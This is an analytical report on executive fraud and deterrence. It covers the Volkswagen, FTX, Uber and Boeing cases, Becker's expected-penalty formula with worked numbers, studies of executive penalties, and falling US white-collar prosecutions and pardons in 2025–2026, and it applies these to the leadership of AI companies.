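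On 26 May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud over the diesel scandal. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, got four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden got two years and seven months. The highest-ranking of the four, the former head of development Heinz-Jakob Neusser, got a suspended sentence of fifteen months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*. The verdicts were open to appeal. A fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026).

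The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in September 2015, and what he knew is still disputed. In an indictment made public in 2018, US prosecutors allege that subordinates told him about the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and that he agreed to keep hiding it. Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. He has not stood trial in the United States. His German trial began in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health, without a verdict.

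Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's Audi subsidiary, confessed that he had realised the cars might be rigged and had let sales continue anyway. A Munich court gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months for fraud in June 2023. German law treats accepting a likely result as a form of intent, but an American court might well have called the same state of mind recklessness.

Calculated gain explains Volkswagen's software better than any other theory, because someone had to deliberately program it to recognise an emissions test. Sutherland's theory helps to explain why so many engineers worked on it for so long. Vaughan's theory doesn't fit, because employees lied to regulators about what the cars were doing. But the people who designed the fraud weren't running the company. US prosecutors allege that Winterkorn, the chief executive, found out about a long-running fraud and kept it going.

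### FTX: a founder with a mission

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and owned most of a trading firm, Alameda Research. Alameda was spending FTX customers' money on trades, loans, property, political donations and investments in other companies, while the customers believed the exchange was holding it. When they rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing.

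Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. Gary Wang, who wrote much of the code, said that as early as 2019 Bankman-Fried had told him to give Alameda special privileges, including the ability to run a negative balance. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, said that in June 2022 he had told her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money. She then prepared several versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a lender, and testified that he chose one that hid the borrowing. Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but had not set out to defraud anyone, and that he didn't grasp the size of the debt until that autumn.

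A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts, two of fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He appealed, and a federal appeals court heard arguments in November 2025.

Kaplan favoured the calculating explanation. At the sentencing he said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted only having made a bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught. Ellison's testimony partly supports this. She said that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in a morality based on doing the most good, and that he would accept a coin flip that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. Someone who thinks like this weighs consequences, but having a lot to lose won't restrain him much because he is willing to bet all of it. The borrowing also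 grew over time, as in Schrand and Zechman's cases, so a few large decisions in 2022 may have followed many small ones.

Bankman-Fried's declared mission was to make a fortune and give it away. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. His reasoning resembles the "higher loyalty" excuse, but Sykes and Matza had in mind loyalty to a gang or a group of friends, and most people can see that a gang's interests are narrower than the public's. Loyalty to humanity doesn't have that obvious limit, and almost any sum of stolen money seems small compared with the interests of all humanity.

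People who work on AI safety have particular reasons to remember this. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, was paying for research on the dangers of advanced AI, and Bankman-Fried's companies had put about $500 million into Anthropic. When FTX failed, the fund's staff resigned and, in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. Many people in the field had taken the fund's money, and some had vouched for Bankman-Fried.

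One of the people it shook was Oliver Habryka, whose organisation, Lightcone, ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on such risks. Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) includes a message he wrote that January explaining why he wanted to close the office. He worried that Anthropic's plan for making AI safe depended on trusting its leaders, and said he had only a "marginally better ability" to distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Others have since quoted the remark in arguments about whether to work at AI companies.

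Habryka was describing the limits of his own judgement, not accusing Anthropic's leaders of fraud, after a man who shared his circle's language and stated values had turned out to be defrauding customers. The same problem applies to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and every other company whose leaders outsiders know mainly through interviews and mission statements.

### Uber: hiding someone else's crime

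Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime. In November 2016 he gave sworn testimony to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after an earlier data breach. Ten days later, hackers told him they had stolen more data. They had taken personal details of about 57 million users and drivers.

Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and nobody told the FTC. Uber's new chief executive made the breach public a year later and dismissed Sullivan. At trial, Sullivan's lawyers argued that he hadn't hidden anything from colleagues and that the legal department was responsible for disclosure.

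In October 2022 a jury convicted him of two felonies, obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' crime. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, knew about it and the payment, according to evidence at the trial. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

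Uber had been the victim of a crime, and Sullivan could have ended the matter by reporting it. He had more legal training than almost any executive and knew that the FTC was already investigating Uber over the same kind of failure. Concealment looks like a terrible idea on a simple calculation, which fits Soltes's theory better than Becker's. But reporting would have brought immediate and certain embarrassment during the investigation, while the penalty for concealment was distant and might never come.

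### Boeing: 346 deaths and no convicted executive

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulators who decide how much training pilots need. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend charges against a company that pays and reforms. Prosecutors said that senior managers had not facilitated the deception. They charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud, alleging that he had learned in 2016 that the flight-control software MCAS could operate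 at much lower speeds than regulators believed and had hidden this from them. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025, the government agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case that November, though he said he doubted that dismissing it served the public, and relatives of the victims asked a higher court to reverse him.

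Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, never faced a criminal charge. The SEC brought a civil case over what he said after the first crash. According to its order, he approved a statement vouching for the aircraft's safety after an internal review had identified MCAS as a safety issue. The SEC found that he had acted negligently, and he paid $1 million in 2022 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

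Boeing is the closest of these cases to Challenger. Engineers assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and react within seconds, and the regulator certified the design. A bad assumption that everyone accepts can kill hundreds of people without anyone intending it. But the case wasn't purely innocent, because Boeing admitted that at least two of its employees misled the regulator. The chief executive wasn't convicted, and the number of deaths isn't evidence about what he knew.

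### What the cases have in common

These cases are most alike in how people responded to bad news. Volkswagen's employees lied when outsiders measured the emissions. Sullivan hid a theft he hadn't caused. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried used customers' money and false balance sheets when lenders wanted repayment. Even at Boeing, the SEC's complaint about the chief executive concerned a statement he approved after a crash.

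Having a lot to lose gives executives a reason to obey the law in ordinary times, but it makes lying more tempting once something has gone wrong. Before then, a rich and respected executive can keep everything by obeying the law, and this is usually the situation people have in mind when they imagine a chief executive calmly considering a felony. After an accident or a failed bet, the same executive may lose the job, the company and the reputation straight away by being honest, while a lie might save them.

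In all four cases, the people deceived also depended on the company for information. Regulators could not see Volkswagen's code working on the road, and FTX's customers could not see its books. Pressure from rivals varied more between cases. Volkswagen was trying to become the world's largest carmaker, and Boeing designed the MAX in a hurry after Airbus began selling a more efficient competitor, but Sullivan's decision had no obvious connection to a rival. A mission played a large part only at FTX.

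Four scandals can't show how common such conduct is, or which of these features cause it. Every case is here because it ended badly, so companies that had an accident under the same pressure and reported it promptly are missing. Plenty of law-abiding companies also have fierce rivals and grand missions. In Schrand and Zechman's study, the boards of 36 misreporting companies were much the same in size and composition as those of similar companies without a scandal. Without that comparison, someone could have blamed the boards for the misreporting.

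With that limit in mind, the leading AI companies share most of these features. They compete intensely, and Habryka was already describing an arms race in early 2023. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its main rivals describe their work in similarly large terms. Outsiders rely heavily on the companies' own accounts of what their systems can do. The companies also release models with known flaws after writing down why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. NASA did something close to this with the O-rings, and the companies, like NASA, may be sincere in doing so.

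Belief in a mission could also make leaders more honest, if the mission is safety. But a leader who thinks rivals would handle the technology worse can use that belief to excuse hiding an accident, since reporting it could let those rivals get ahead. The leaders in these four cases didn't have to be unusual people to face that kind of choice, and an AI company can face it whenever one of its systems does serious harm that nobody outside the company has noticed yet.

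## What does deterrence theory predict for an executive, given the penalties executives face?

The claim that chief executives have too much to lose is a claim about deterrence, which means preventing crime through fear of its consequences. Economists have reduced deterrence to a short formula, which shows how much besides a large potential loss must be true for the threat of punishment to work. Only data can show whether real executives behave as the formula predicts.

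### Becker's model

The standard model comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a paper that first appeared in 1968. In Becker's account, people offend if they expect to end up better off than they would by doing something legal with the same time and money. Criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. In the simplest case, where only money matters, a crime pays if

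*b > p × f*

Here *b* is the gain, *p* is the chance of conviction and *f* is the punishment, converted into money. The expected penalty is *p* times *f*. A one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine is an expected penalty of $500,000, which shouldn't deter anyone who expects to make $1 million.

The model also puts a monetary cost on prison: the income the prisoner loses plus the value they put on their freedom. Becker pointed out that the same sentence therefore generally costs more to someone who could earn more outside. This is the theory's best support for the reassuring argument.

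People with experience of the courts tend to think that the certainty of punishment (how likely it is) deters more than its severity (how heavy it is). In the simple formula the two count equally, because doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. Becker showed that if certainty does deter offenders more, then within this model they must like risk. A certain loss of $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected cost, and only someone who likes risk would fear the certain loss more. This is a concern for anyone who relies on heavy but unlikely sentences to restrain company founders, many of whom got where they are by taking large gambles.

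Catching people is expensive, so a government facing offenders who are indifferent to risk could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few severely. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) lists several reasons why this fails in practice. Offenders may not have enough money to pay large fines. The state has to keep its heaviest sentences for the worst crimes, and it may be unwilling to impose a long prison term for a fairly minor one. Very heavy penalties can also frighten innocent people into pleading guilty.

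### A formula for executives

An executive can lose a career without ever seeing a courtroom. To allow for this, the formula needs to separate detection from conviction:

*b > p·c·S + p·R*

Now *p* is the chance that somebody detects the crime, and *c* is the chance of conviction after detection. *S* is the loss the executive suffers from the sentence. *R* is the loss of job and reputation that follows detection, with or without a conviction. If the executive also has to hand back the gain, *R* includes that too.

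In an invented example, a crime would gain an executive $20 million, a sentence would cost $100 million, and losing the job and reputation would cost $30 million. The chance of detection is 0.3, and the chance of conviction after detection is also 0.3. The sentence adds 0.3 × 0.3 × $100 million = $9 million to the expected penalty. The job and reputation are lost on detection, even without a conviction, so they add 0.3 × $30 million = $9 million. The total of $18 million is less than the gain, so the formula predicts the crime even though the executive could lose $130 million.

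| Change to the numbers | From the sentence | From job and reputation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Detection rises from 0.3 to 0.45 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| The sentence doubles to 200 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| The chance of conviction doubles to 0.6 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Job and reputation double to 60 | 9 | 18 | 27 |

Any of these changes would deter the crime, but detection only has to rise by half to match the effect of doubling one of the others. Detection multiplies both parts of the penalty, whereas a longer sentence matters only if someone notices the crime and a court convicts, which happens 9% of the time here. The advantage grows when convictions are rarer. If *c* is 0.1, the expected penalty starts at 12. Doubling the sentence raises it to only 15, while raising detection to 0.45 brings it to 18.

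The reassuring argument rests on *S* and *R*, which are large for a famous chief executive, but it leaves out the other three terms. The gain may also be larger, and it needn't be money, since an executive might break the law to save the company or keep control of it. A leader who controls what outsiders learn may be less likely to be detected, and one with excellent lawyers may be less likely to be convicted. The formula also depends on a working government to punish the crime, which someone using AI to seize power might not expect.

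The scandals at Volkswagen, FTX and Uber involved people hiding something that had already gone wrong, and the formula helps explain why that situation is so dangerous. Suppose a company's product has done serious harm that nobody outside has noticed, and the chief executive would certainly lose the same job and reputation, worth 30, by reporting it. Hiding the harm avoids that loss, so the gain from the crime is now 30 instead of 20, while the expected penalty is still 18. Raising detection to 0.45 was enough before, but that makes the expected penalty only 27, so detection would now have to exceed 0.5. Reducing what the executive loses by reporting honestly would also work, because it shrinks the gain from lying.

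### What the executive believes

An executive decides based on their own estimate of the chance of detection. With the starting numbers, an executive who estimates that chance at 0.1 instead of 0.3 faces an expected penalty of 6 by their own calculation. The true chance makes no difference until someone discovers the crime.

Executives may well think they are unlikely to be caught. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) cites a survey in which 60% of finance chiefs thought that companies misreport because they expect nobody to notice. Schrand and Zechman suspected that overconfident people start many accounting frauds, and such people may not expect to need a cover-up at all. Companies also make many decisions in small groups. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) cites role-playing experiments in which business people took bigger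 risks together than alone, and Coffee thought the most likely reason was that groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because the experiments are old and the literature he cites also includes shifts towards caution.

An executive's guess could also be too high. Nobody knows the true rate for most corporate crimes, and a vivid prosecution of a rival might frighten executives more than the real risk justifies. That would strengthen deterrence at little cost to the government.

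Punishment also comes late. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried about a year after FTX failed, but the court in Braunschweig took almost ten years to convict Volkswagen's managers. Suppose the executive in the example cares 10% less about a loss for each year it is delayed, and expects to lose the job after three years and go to prison after seven. The job and reputation then add about 6.6 to the expected penalty instead of 9. The prison sentence adds 4.3 instead of 9, a larger drop because prison comes later. The total falls from 18 to about 11.

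A booming market can lengthen the delay. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett studied chief executives suspected of profiting from backdated stock options. Investors seem not to have disciplined them while the market was optimistic, but these executives were more likely to lose their jobs when it fell. If that pattern is general, executives have least to fear when their companies can most easily raise money.

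### Why companies are harder to deter

Prosecutors often punish the company, but Coffee argued that a company is often harder to deter than a person, even though it has more money and keeps better accounts of its costs. Courts can't imprison a company, so the law has to rely mainly on fines, and no fine can take more than the company has.

Coffee called the result the deterrence trap. If a crime would earn a company $1 million and the chance of detection is 25%, a fine of $4 million makes the expected penalty equal to the gain. If the chance is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million. A company worth only $10 million can't pay that, so no fine will deter it. Coffee thought such cases were realistic because many corporate crimes are easy to hide and highly profitable. People who overpay because of a price-fixing deal, or who buy an unsafe product, may never learn that anyone has wronged them.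 But he thought price-fixing was harder to hide in one respect, because it needs so many participants that somebody is likely to expose it.

A similar problem arises even when the company is rich. A ruinous fine hurts workers and small shareholders who did nothing wrong, so prosecutors hesitate to seek one and judges hesitate to impose one. *The Cost of Doing Business*, an early draft of *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, concludes that fines large enough to deter are "well outside the possibility set for policymakers". The later version found that repeat offenders were much larger than the other companies but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value.

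Companies caught committing fraud can also lose customers and investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misrepresenting their finances lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through formal penalties. Their market value fell by an average of 41% after the news spread, according to the University of Washington, where Karpoff worked. Customers left, and borrowing became more expensive. A company therefore risks losing much more from accounting fraud than the fines alone. But customers and lenders have a special reason to avoid a company that lied about its finances, and they may care less if it has secretly harmed strangers.

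Shareholders bear most of these losses, and they usually aren't the people who chose to commit the crime. A chief executive who owns 1% of a company might collect a $20 million bonus by faking its profits. If the company later pays a $500 million fine, the executive's share is $5 million and the other shareholders bear the remaining $495 million. The executive could also have sold most of their stock while the price was high. The problem is smaller for a founder who owns half the company and can't sell, because half of any fine would come out of the founder's own wealth.

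The gap between personal and corporate interests can be even wider further down the company. Coffee describes a manager who has a 50% chance of being dismissed for missing a profit target and could avoid dismissal by committing a crime with a 40% chance of detection. The manager might accept those odds even though the company never would. Coffee thought lower and middle managers committed most corporate crime for this reason, under pressure from a head office that demanded results and didn't ask about methods. The person at the top may then be reckless, wilfully blind or unaware.

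Insurance and indemnification weaken the threat further. Indemnification is the company's promise to pay a manager's legal costs, and sometimes fines and settlements, for things done on the job. The practice is common, partly because few people would become directors without it. Insurance for directors and officers typically pays for lawyers until a court makes a final finding of deliberate fraud. Neither protects an executive from prison. Arlen and Kraakman also point out that a company has no reason to compensate managers for the risk of punishment for deliberate crimes it doesn't want. So these arrangements protect careless executives better than knowing criminals, though they can protect both when a case settles without deciding intent.

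### Why punish people as well as companies?

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) shows why the government can't always just fine a company and rely on it to punish its employees hard enough, even when the company wants them to behave.

In their example, a careful employee has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm, and a careless one has a 4% chance. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. The company has to pay for any accident, so it wants employees to take care, but the most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wages of about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, an expected loss of about $970. That is less than the $2,000 cost of taking care, so the employee doesn't take care.

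If the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the employee stands to lose about $133,000 in total. The state can collect such a fine because it collects debts more effectively than a company and can jail people who don't pay. Reducing the chance of an accident by three percentage points now saves the employee $4,000 on average, which makes taking care the better choice. The company has to offer slightly higher wages to people who risk a fine, but it saves much more because there are fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell show that prison can be worth adding when even the largest collectable fine is too small, if it doesn't cost society too much.

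The employee in this argument is careless, not a knowing criminal, so the argument also covers recklessness and negligence. It applies even more strongly to a chief executive, because a board can dismiss its chief executive and cancel a bonus, but the harm a large company does can be a thousand times any executive's pay.

Punishing only individuals would not be enough either. Individuals can rarely pay for all the harm, and a company can often find the culprit more cheaply than the government can. Arlen and Kraakman therefore want companies to have a reason to investigate. But a company that investigates may be collecting evidence against itself. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of paying a bribe, the government has a 20% chance of then finding out, and the fine is $50 million. The expected fine is $1 million. An internal audit programme cuts the chance of a bribe to 6%, but its records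 raise the chance of discovery to 60%. The expected fine rises to $1.8 million, so a company that cares only about fines will not run the audits, even though they reduce bribery.

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high fine for companies in general and a much lower one for those that monitor their staff and report the misconduct they find. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties as harsh as the one that destroyed Arthur Andersen can discourage professional firms from monitoring at all. In companies with many outside shareholders, managers bear most of the burden of policing but don't directly pay the fines, which is another reason to be able to punish them personally.

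Coffee adds a practical reason to pursue both the company and its managers. The same evidence can often be used against both, and each defendant has an incentive to implicate the others in return for a lighter sentence. This raises the chance of conviction in the executive's formula without a longer investigation.

### What happens to executives whose misconduct comes to light

Karpoff, Lee and Martin, the economists who measured companies' lost reputation, also studied what happens to individuals. They traced all 2,206 people whom the SEC or the Justice Department held responsible for financial misrepresentation in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Many also lost money on their shares, paid fines or faced restrictions on future work. Of the whole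 group, 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, including prison sentences averaging 4.3 years.

These penalties were severe, but they fell on people whom regulators had already investigated and named in a case. Most people who misreport are never named in one. The 28% is close to the 0.3 used for *c* in the example, but it describes the risk after the government has brought a case. A fraud can also come to light through a shareholder lawsuit, without a criminal investigation. Soltes's figures put a public company's yearly chance of a criminal sanction at about a tenth of its chance of a securities lawsuit. The comparison is crude because the two cover different offences, but it suggests that 0.3 is too high when detection includes lawsuits.

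Amiram and colleagues studied misconduct between 2003 and 2015 and counted the benefits to executives, which earlier researchers had left out. They took serious cases from SEC actions, shareholder lawsuits and corrections to published accounts. On average, the executives gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million when it came out. Most of the loss came from falling share prices and forgone earnings. One finance chief in their data paid $130,000 in fines and repayment of profits and lost about $7.1 million on shares, although $3.8 million of that loss only reversed an earlier rise in the share price.

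Companies fired 39% of these executives, far below the 93% who lost their jobs in the earlier study. At least some of the difference arises because the studies counted different people and different kinds of departure. The earlier figure covers only people the government held responsible and includes every departure up to the end of the case. The later one also covers lawsuits and corrected accounts, and includes only dismissals around the time the misconduct became public. Estimates of how many chief executives lose their jobs after serious misreporting range from 29% to 88% across studies, so *R* depends heavily on how the scandal becomes public and who is on the board.

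About 26% of the executives in the study by Amiram and colleagues came out ahead financially even after discovery. Those who did tended to own less of their company's stock, and only 7% of them lost their jobs. In the SEC cases, fewer than 3% came out ahead, which suggests that formal enforcement makes a large difference when it happens.

These averages allow a rough test of the formula. If an executive gains $10 million from misconduct and loses $26.7 million on discovery, misconduct breaks even when the chance of detection is about 37%. The best estimate of that chance for accounting misconduct is about a third, so on average it would be slightly profitable. However, the sample excludes people under criminal investigation, and the figures don't count disgrace. A 10% chance of conviction after discovery would make misconduct unprofitable on average if the executive valued avoiding prison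 at more than $33 million, as most rich people surely do.

Outcomes vary widely around the average, though. Amiram and colleagues asked how many of their executives would have expected to profit if each had known their own gains and losses in advance. More than half would have if the chance of detection were 25%, and 78% would have if it were 5%. No one has such precise knowledge, and the cases aren't a random sample of frauds. Still, the financial penalties seem large enough to deter many executives but too small to deter many others.

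### Do prosecutors go easy on executives?

People often complain that executives escape prison for crimes that would send an ordinary employee there. Hopkins, Donelson and Tillet tested this in a working paper summarised by UVA Darden, the business school where Hopkins teaches. They used more than 7,000 cases that agencies had referred to the Justice Department, including cases prosecutors declined, and a separate set of SEC insider-trading complaints from 2003 to 2022.

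Executives were 23% less likely to face prosecution than other people accused of similar white-collar crimes. But once charged, executives were 12% more likely to get a jail sentence, and their sentences were nearly eight months longer. These differences roughly cancelled out, so executives faced about the same expected legal penalty as the other accused people. The researchers think prosecutors choose these cases carefully because losing to a famous defendant is embarrassing. Cases against executives were twice as likely to go to trial and took 341 days longer.

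This is good evidence that executives aren't immune, but it doesn't show that penalties deter them as much as they deter employees. Executives in this study were less likely to be punished than employees, but their punishments were more severe. If offenders like risk, as Becker inferred, that combination deters executives less than the expected penalty suggests. An executive can also often gain far more from a crime than an employee can, so an equal penalty may not be enough. And the study covers only cases that an agency has referred, so it can't show whether executives are better at avoiding referral.

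Large companies often settle without any individual facing charges. They may sign a deferred prosecution agreement, like Boeing's in 2021, or a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file no charges. The Justice Department's reason for using them, quoted in Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, is that a conviction can disproportionately harm shareholders, employees and others who aren't guilty. Most such agreements have involved a fine, ethical training and a better compliance programme, according to The New York Review of Books.

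Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, counted 306 of these agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with only 34% of them. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers, and 26 were chief executives, about one for every twelve agreements. Of the 308 people convicted, 42% went to prison, for an average of 40 months. Prosecutors lost about 15% of the cases through dismissals, acquittals and successful appeals, which Garrett considers far more than usual in white-collar cases.

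He thinks much of the problem is proving what any one person intended in a complicated organisation, even when the company hands over its emails and interviews. Senior people may also control the negotiations and offer their subordinates for prosecution. Sometimes there may be no guilty executive to charge. In September 2015 the Justice Department announced that a company would get credit for cooperating only if it supplied all the relevant facts about the individuals involved.

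The pattern continues. *Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and an American payment processor agreed to pay a combined $600 million over illegal drugs and pill presses sold through Alibaba's websites. Both companies accepted responsibility for the agreed facts and received non-prosecution agreements. By 20 July, prosecutors had not announced a related case against any individual.

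### Fewer prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Federal prosecutors have been bringing fewer white-collar cases for decades, under presidents of both parties. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compiles the government's case records. Its report *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) lists 10,909 prosecutions in fiscal year 1995 and 4,332 in 2024, and projects 3,862 for 2025. Wiggins and Palma's *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026), using TRAC's data, reported that 2025 had fewer prosecutions than any year since at least 1986.

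Federal prosecutors brought 85,645 new cases in 2025, about 5.5% more than the year before, according to *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* (Wiggins, 2026). In TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025*, immigration accounts for 53% of the cases through September and white-collar crime for 4%. *Trump's Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* (Morales and Armstrong, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also dropped about 23,000 criminal investigations, including some into white-collar crime, in the first six months of Donald Trump's second term.

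The broad white-collar figures include many small frauds that don't involve company leaders, but narrower measures have fallen too. Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime* (2026) counts 51 prosecuted financial fraud cases in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 73. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that investigations of tax schemes fell by 63% and fines for money-laundering violations fell by 54%.

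The government has also dropped actions against some companies. McQuade's (2026) opinion column, *The 'war on fraud' is targeting the wrong crimes*, criticises the Justice Department for dismissing corporate cases that prosecutors had already investigated and charged. In *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, counts 205 corporations that have benefited from cancelled enforcement actions.

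The Justice Department says its policy is to pursue individual wrongdoers, and its 2025 review emphasises fraud against taxpayers. The White House has announced a new national fraud division, and the law firm Mintz (2026) expects closer scrutiny of companies with government contracts or large import businesses. *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats the review as evidence against predictions of a dramatic decline in enforcement. In Bloomberg Law's *US Prosecutor in NY Says 2025 Was 'Reset' for White-Collar Crime* (2025), the Brooklyn prosecutor Alixandra Smith blames a hiring freeze and a government shutdown for the fall in cases. She said her office had since hired many new people and still made white-collar crime a priority.

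Fewer prosecutions most directly reduce the chance of conviction. If that chance falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the worked example, the expected penalty drops from 18 to 12. The part that comes from losing a job and reputation stays at 9, because directors, journalists and investors can act without a prosecution. But they get some of their information from government investigators, so the chance of detection may fall too.

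### Pardons

A president can cancel a federal sentence. *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) reports that more than half of the 88 individual pardons Trump granted in the first year of his second term were for white-collar offences. The 88 exclude the roughly 1,500 people he pardoned over the attack on the Capitol. The white-collar recipients included Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and had pleaded guilty over money laundering on it, and the billionaire Joe Lewis, who had pleaded guilty to insider trading.

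Estimates of the money involved vary because people count different things:

- Courts had ordered the recipients of the 88 pardons to pay more than $298 million in fines and restitution, as Auston-Babcock and Shannon calculated.
- A CBS News investigation, as described by Erfan (2026), in *Trump’s Pardons ERASED $119 Million Owed to Fraud Victims*, counted only restitution still unpaid at the time of clemency. It found $119.4 million across more than 160 clemency orders up to October 2026.
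- House Judiciary Democrats (2026) put the loss in restitution and fines at nearly $1.7 billion. Morrison (2026), in *Other presidents have let white‑collar criminals dodge financial penalties*, gives the same total for forgiven financial obligations.

Trump's first-term clemency usually shortened prison sentences but left financial penalties in place, according to the House Judiciary Democrats. *Trump Erases Corporate Convictions With Unprecedented Pardons* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported in July that Trump was now also using pardons to erase corporations' criminal penalties.

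Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee allege that people obtain pardons by paying for access to President Trump's circle. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, has defended the process, saying that lawyers review every request and that Trump is most interested in people whom the previous administration "overprosecuted" (quoted in Auston-Babcock and Shannon).

Pardons weaken deterrence only if executives think they might get one. If the executive in the worked example expects a 50% chance of a pardon that would cancel the entire prison sentence, the sentence adds 4.5 to the expected penalty instead of 9, and the total falls from 18 to 13.5. This slightly overstates the effect, because a pardon can't return months already spent in prison. But an executive who believes that political friends can secure clemency will expect a lower penalty, which can weaken deterrence even if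 the belief is wrong.

A presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes or stop most private lawsuits. Federal prosecutors usually have at least five years to bring charges, so an executive who commits a federal felony in December 2026 could be prosecuted under the president who takes office in January 2029, unless pardoned first.

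## Does the threat of punishment reduce corporate crime?

Becker's model predicts that companies and executives will commit fewer crimes if punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing companies that face different laws, penalties or inspections, and by describing a crime to managers and asking whether they would commit it. The results support the prediction less clearly than one might expect, but the research is too weak to refute it.

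### Averaging the studies

The broadest review of this research is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), sponsored by the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of evidence on social policy. Simpson and colleagues searched for English-language studies from before 2012 that tested whether legal or regulatory action reduces corporate crime. They found 265 eligible studies, but many didn't report enough data to calculate an effect. The review ended up with 159 effects, 78% of them from the United States.

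They defined corporate crime as any conduct on a company's behalf that the law punishes, including civil and administrative violations as well as felonies. Almost half of the effects concerned environmental offences, and 30% concerned finance, antitrust or trade. The outcomes varied by study and included factories' emissions, factory injuries and managers' stated willingness to break the law.

Some studies compared two groups, such as companies that did and didn't face a particular law. The reviewers measured the difference in offending between the groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much offending normally varies. Other studies related the amount of enforcement to the amount of offending, and the reviewers measured that relationship with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In both cases a positive number means less crime where enforcement is stronger.

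The table gives the average effects from studies that collected data at a single point in time, with the number of effects in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. "Punishment" includes prosecutions, fines and jail sentences, while "regulatory policy" mostly concerns how likely an agency is to find violations, for example how often it inspects.

| Type of action | Effect on individuals | Effect on companies |
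|---|---|---|
| Laws | Too few studies | Difference 0.02 (5) |
| Punishment | Correlation 0.03 (11); difference 0.03 (6) | Correlation 0.08 (10); difference 0.20 (5) |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation 0.10* (2) | Correlation −0.06 (18); difference 0.87* (8) |
| Several types combined | Correlation 0.10* (5) | Correlation 0.11* (6) |

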